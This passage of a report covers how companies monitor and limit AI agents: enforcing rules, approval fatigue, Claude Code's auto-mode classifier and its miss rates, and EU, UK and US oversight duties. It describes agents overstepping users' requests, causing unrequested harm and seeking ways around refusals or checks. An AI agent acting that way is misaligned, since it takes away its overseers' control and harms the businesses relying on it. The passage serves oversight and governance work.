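One obstacle is that companies often cannot express a task's limits in a form that software can apply. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules that software projects write in the instruction file for Claude Code. Using an automatic classifier, it estimates that Claude Code's built-in controls could cover 16.6% of these rules, though human labels indicated that this figure was too high. "Never commit secrets" is a typical example of a rule that is hard to enforce, because permission rules match commands and locations but do not inspect content. Business rules such as "make no new commitments" are probably at least as hard to translate.

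Fear of disruption is another reason organisations stop short of enforcement. Nandakumara told Help Net Security that the day for tightening an agent's limits "rarely comes", and companies' incentives make that plausible. If a new rule blocks a legitimate payment, the vendor complains the same day and everyone knows who switched the rule on. If the rule stays in shadow mode, a bad payment may never happen, and it will be less obvious who should have prevented it if one does.

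Enforcement is more disruptive when an agent has no owner. The TechRadar piece advises naming an owner for every agent before enforcing anything against it, because otherwise nobody can fix or exempt the agent, and a block turns into an incident. If the invoice rule blocks the rent payment and nobody can authorise an exception, the quickest remedy is to switch the rule off.

The controls also take work to build. Oswal and Cadeddu estimate that an agent under their system needs several times as much code as one without controls, although later agents can reuse most of it. The largest obstacle to adoption they have encountered is the extra software that must run beside each agent to manage its credentials.

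### The case for waiting

Some delay is sensible. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight. A company can make a rough comparison before it enforces a rule. Let b be the number of bad runs the rule would stop in a month and L the average loss each would have caused. Let g be the number of legitimate runs it would block and C the average cost of sorting one out. Enforcement is worth it if:

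bL > gC

Suppose the invoice rule would stop 300 runs a month, 50 of them bad. Each bad run would lose $400 on average, and each wrong block would cost $30 in clerk time. Enforcement would then save $20,000 a month and cost $7,500. If only five of the 300 were bad, it would save $2,000 and cost $8,850, and the company should improve the rule before enforcing it. The loss figure, L, should include only losses that enforcement would prevent. If the agent would find another way to renew the subscription, the saving is zero.

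### Approvals granted by habit

Holding doubtful payments for approval seems to avoid blocking legitimate ones, but it works only if people read the requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate alone does not show carelessness. The experiment in which paid testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands is stronger evidence. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so a long record of approvals may reflect fatigue more than trust.

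Many people turn off permission requests. Anthropic found that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports involving agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had approval to proceed without asking, and in 31, the request gave the user too little information. One request to run a setup script looked routine, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run.

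More informative approval requests should help reviewers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. "Pay a listed vendor $400" looks routine, but "renew the signing service for a year, with no approved invoice" gives a reviewer a reason to ask questions. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, what it will change and where anything will be sent.

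Companies can also ask for approval less often, for example by having users approve a plan instead of each command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which may mean that they read plans more carefully than single commands, or that plans are wrong more often. However, a plan to process the day's invoices would not have mentioned the renewal. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that running the agent in a closed environment cut the number of approval requests by 84%. This works for commands that affect only the closed environment, but a payment has effects outside it.

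### What Claude Code's automatic checks get wrong

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to a second model. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research and five commercial agents, finds that such a model is often the only alternative to frequent permission requests, and that users may have little control over it. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by 12 November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

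Anthropic has published error rates from several tests.

| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that overstepped the user's request | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Attacks written with Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Not stated | Missed 7%, down from 12% before changes |

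The miss rate is highest for the real cases, which most resemble the subscription renewal. Anthropic calls auto mode an improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who read every request carefully. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison left out unflagged sessions.

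It is harder to judge how much legitimate work the check blocks. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow people down. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, about 10% of sessions would include a denial even if the agent never did anything wrong, assuming about 26 checked actions per session. Gusto would need to review a sample of the denials to know how many were useful.

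A model like this could monitor the invoice agent for commitments that nobody has managed to describe in a rule. The company would still need its fixed rule about invoices, because a miss rate anywhere near 17% would be too high for the model to be the only safeguard on the bank account.

### When to move a rule to enforcement

The TechRadar piece suggests monitoring for two weeks, then blocking in the smallest useful area and measuring complaints before expanding. Two weeks is a reasonable minimum for a rule about daily work, but it could miss month-end payments. A company can set conditions based on evidence as well as time. The thresholds below are examples for the invoice rule, and a rule that protects larger sums would justify different ones.

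| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Someone owns the rule and the agent | A named person can grant an exception within two hours, and a named deputy does so in a drill |
| The rule recognises what it should | It refuses 20 out of 20 test payments without an approved invoice, including some that a script or another agent requests |
| The shadow period covers the real work | It includes at least one month end and 1,000 runs, with no change to the agent's model, tools or instructions |
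| Few legitimate runs would stop | A clerk has read the first denial in every affected run, and the rule would wrongly stop fewer than 1% of all runs |
| The benefit exceeds the cost | bL is greater than gC, using the clerk's counts |
| The agent cannot avoid or alter the check | Its credentials cannot change the rule, and attempts to pay by other routes fail |
| A failure is safe | When staff switch the check off, payments wait and someone receives an alert within five minutes |
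| The company can reverse the decision | Staff can return this rule to shadow mode within ten minutes without switching off other limits |

If the rule passes, the company can enforce it for one team for a month. During that time it should measure what the shadow log could not, including how long exceptions take, whether the agent looks for ways around a refusal, and whether staff start paying invoices outside the system. It should also check a sample of approved exceptions to see whether people still read them.

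The company should set a decision date when it first puts the rule into shadow mode. On that date the owner must enforce the rule, correct it and set a new date, or delete it.

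## What laws and regulators require after approval

The company chose its own tests and deadlines for the invoice rule, and in most places no AI law would have required them. The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring of systems it classes as high-risk, but its list of high-risk uses does not include paying suppliers. The UK's financial regulator expects firms to monitor their AI under existing rules. In the United States, NIST has published research on monitoring, but that research imposes no duties.

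### Duties for high-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, while a deployer uses a system in its work. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an annotated copy of the amended Act, shows that the Act covers providers based outside the EU if they supply systems there. The Act also covers systems used only inside the company that built them, so a company that builds an agent for its own staff is both provider and deployer.

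High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure, according to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues note that the list also includes credit scoring, so lending agents like those in their simulation would be high-risk at a European bank. The second group is AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as medical devices.

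Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use, its provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. For employment systems, the provider does this itself, without an outside inspector. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Tuan and Sanyal proposed a much broader trigger, under which any change of model voids the approval. Under the Act, the provider may have to test the updated system to find out whether an unplanned model update requires a new assessment.

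High-risk systems must also log events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, but for most systems the Act does not list the fields a log must contain. A log could arguably comply without recording the task behind each action, the information an investigator would most need in a case like the subscription renewal.

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after it goes into use. The provider must follow a written plan, collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and check that the system still complies. Some of this data may come from deployers. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them.

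Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26*), so vague instructions from the provider may lead to weak monitoring. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the authority and the provider or distributor without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately. Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months and, if they use the system in the workplace, tell affected workers (European Commission, *Article 26*).

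None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for the Annex III uses.

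### One agent that screens applicants and one that pays invoices

Suppose the company also wants an agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and invites the best ones to interview. Recruitment is a listed use, so this agent will be high-risk. The table shows who will have each duty under the high-risk rules, which apply from December 2027.

| Duty | Screening agent bought from a supplier | Screening agent the company builds | Invoice agent |
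|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the system before use | Supplier | Company | Nobody |
| Reassess it after a substantial modification | Whoever makes the modification | Company | Nobody |
| Build in automatic logging | Supplier | Company | Nobody |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Each for the logs it controls | Company | Nobody |
| Monitor performance throughout the system's life (Article 72) | Supplier | Company | Nobody |
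| Monitor use, and suspend it if there is a risk (Article 26) | Company | Company | Nobody |

A company that sets up a general office agent to rank job applicants gives the agent a high-risk purpose and becomes its provider, with the provider's duties, even if it didn't mean to develop anything. A member of staff could do this in an afternoon with an agent that nobody has reviewed. The Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks, so an agent that only converts applications into a standard format might be exempt, but one that ranks people probably would not be.

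Other laws, such as those on accounting and data protection, still apply to the invoice agent, but the high-risk rules do not require anyone to watch for an unauthorised renewal. That could change if the company used the agent to score how well its accounts clerks worked, which would probably count as a listed employment use even if the software stayed the same.

The Act imposes fewer duties on the use of an agent able to misdirect $400,000 in a day than on one that sorts applications, because its high-risk rules are mainly about harm to people. The company already has a strong reason to protect its own money, but a rejected applicant has little chance of finding out what the screening agent did.

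*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, written for the original deadline by the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, describes the evidence a deployer needs. To show human oversight, a company needs more than an organisation chart. It should be able to name the reviewer and explain what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where problems go next. It also needs a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies, but they often cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system or that someone knows how to retrieve its logs.

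Keeping logs for only six months could also make discrimination harder to detect. In the lending example, detecting a 5-point gap between two groups could take about 1,600 applicants from each group, or eight months at 200 per group a month. A company that deletes its only record of the decisions after six months will never have more than 1,200 per group. The Act sets six months as a minimum and requires deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, so they have good reason to keep at least the decisions for longer.

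The company also has to know each applicant's group, which is often sensitive personal data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing such data to detect certain biases. This may remove one obstacle to checking the screening agent's results across all applicants.

### What the general-purpose AI code adds

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is for companies that develop AI models. Companies with the most advanced models can sign its safety and security chapter, which commits them to assessing the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including after release. They can use the code to show that they comply with the separate rules for such models in the EU's AI Act.

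The commitment binds the model providers that signed it, not the companies that use agents built on their models. It covers large-scale dangers, such as help with major cyberattacks, so a provider could fulfil it without examining how a customer's agent handles invoices. The customer may benefit if the provider fixes a fault in the model, but it cannot count the provider's assessments as its own monitoring.

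### Good practice for financial firms in the UK

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published examples of good and poor practice in using AI on 19 October 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the examples are illustrative and create no new requirements. They are relevant to AI that regulated firms build, buy or use, including agents. A bank could use them to review its invoice agent, but a manufacturer's invoice agent would normally be outside the FCA's remit.

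The FCA found that firms using AI safely had clear accountability, continuous monitoring, and defined triggers for passing problems to someone more senior. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), other firms added governance only after deployment or failed to adapt monitoring as their systems changed. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that when firms deployed AI before settling who was responsible for it, staff had no clear way to escalate emerging risks or challenge decisions, and governance added later left gaps in accountability.

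The FCA wants meaningful human oversight, but Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the regulator also warns firms against relying too heavily on a person to prevent bad outcomes. If someone would have to keep stepping in, the firm should consider changing the model or its use. This is sound advice, given how many dangerous commands the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved. Mondaq also recommends that firms map where they and their suppliers use AI, which for agents would amount to keeping a register. The FCA itself suggests negotiating contracts that give firms notice of suppliers' model updates.

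The publication adds no requirements, but firms must still follow the existing rules. The FCA said in a further statement on 24 November that it expects firms to show they understand how much autonomy their systems have and what controls are needed to manage the risks in real time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The FCA can fine firms that break its rules and ban individuals from regulated work. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* adds that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if a supplier built the system.

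Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. Firms will need good records to report near misses, because a payment stopped at the last moment, for example, causes no loss that anyone would notice.

These expectations already matter to many firms. In a survey that the FCA and the Bank of England published in October, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents. Most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. The figures describe only the firms that took part, and Legal 500 cautions against comparing them directly with earlier surveys.

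### What NIST has published

NIST's main work on monitoring is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. NIST presents the report as a map of the obstacles to effective monitoring. It does not set requirements or prescribe a method that companies could adopt.

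The report divides monitoring into six kinds, which check whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it resists attacks and misuse, whether it complies with the law, and what wider effects it has. A single monitor is unlikely to cover all six. For example, an agent that screens applicants could run without interruption and resist every attack while discriminating against some of them.

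Rao and colleagues found that the field lacks trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others did not know how to respond to an anomaly, or whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Metrics also tend to be specific to a use, which makes general tools harder to build. For example, a measure of wrongly paid invoices would be useless for an agent that screens applicants.

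Some obstacles are specific to agents. Methods for giving agents identifiers are not yet mature or standardised, so unexpected activity is difficult to trace. Both the agent and the systems around it may change, and workshop participants worried about monitoring new features that suppliers add at short notice. The workshops took place in spring 2025, and products have improved since, but the Zenity and Token Security surveys suggest that many companies still had similar problems months later.

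NIST's summary of the replies to its request about agent security also sets no requirements. It reports respondents' opinions, including wide agreement that familiar cybersecurity principles need adapting for agents, but does not test their proposals. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues see NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative as part of a wider move towards monitoring agents as they run and limiting their autonomy. Rao and colleagues refer to a government memorandum that sets continuous-monitoring requirements for federal agencies, but those requirements do not cover private companies' internal agents.

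### A duty to monitor and a method that works

The gap is partly legal. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems have not started, and they will not cover an ordinary invoice agent when they do. Lawmakers could bring these duties into force, extend them to such agents, and require logs to identify the task behind each action. Even without a better monitor, such duties would give companies a reason to name an owner, keep usable logs and decide who may stop an agent.

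Privacy law can also hinder monitoring. Under Article 72, a supplier may need data from its customers to learn how its screening agent performs. But Rao and colleagues cite research showing that activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent. Even with names removed, the times and details of an agent's actions can identify the person using it. Promises of confidentiality to business customers may also prevent sharing.

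Legislation cannot easily fix the technical limits of monitoring. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend a system when it has reason to believe there is a risk. If its monitor misses the problem and nobody complains, the deployer may never have such a reason. Gauci's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production* draws on NIST's work to describe this kind of mismatch between what regulation requires and what the technology can do. A law could set a maximum miss rate, but companies cannot yet measure their miss rates reliably on real work.

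International guidance does not provide the missing method either. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out priorities for AI safety research, with contributions from more than 100 people in 13 countries. A companion report on agents gives ten principles, including auditability, assurance while the agent runs, and the ability to interrupt it. According to the report, some of the practices behind these principles are well established, but others, especially for groups of agents, are still research problems.

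This difference in maturity affects what a regulator can reasonably demand. It can expect an employer to compare the screening agent's pass rates across groups, because statisticians know how to do that. It would find it harder to penalise a company whose monitor missed an agent's unauthorised inference, because there is no accepted standard for what a competent monitor should catch.
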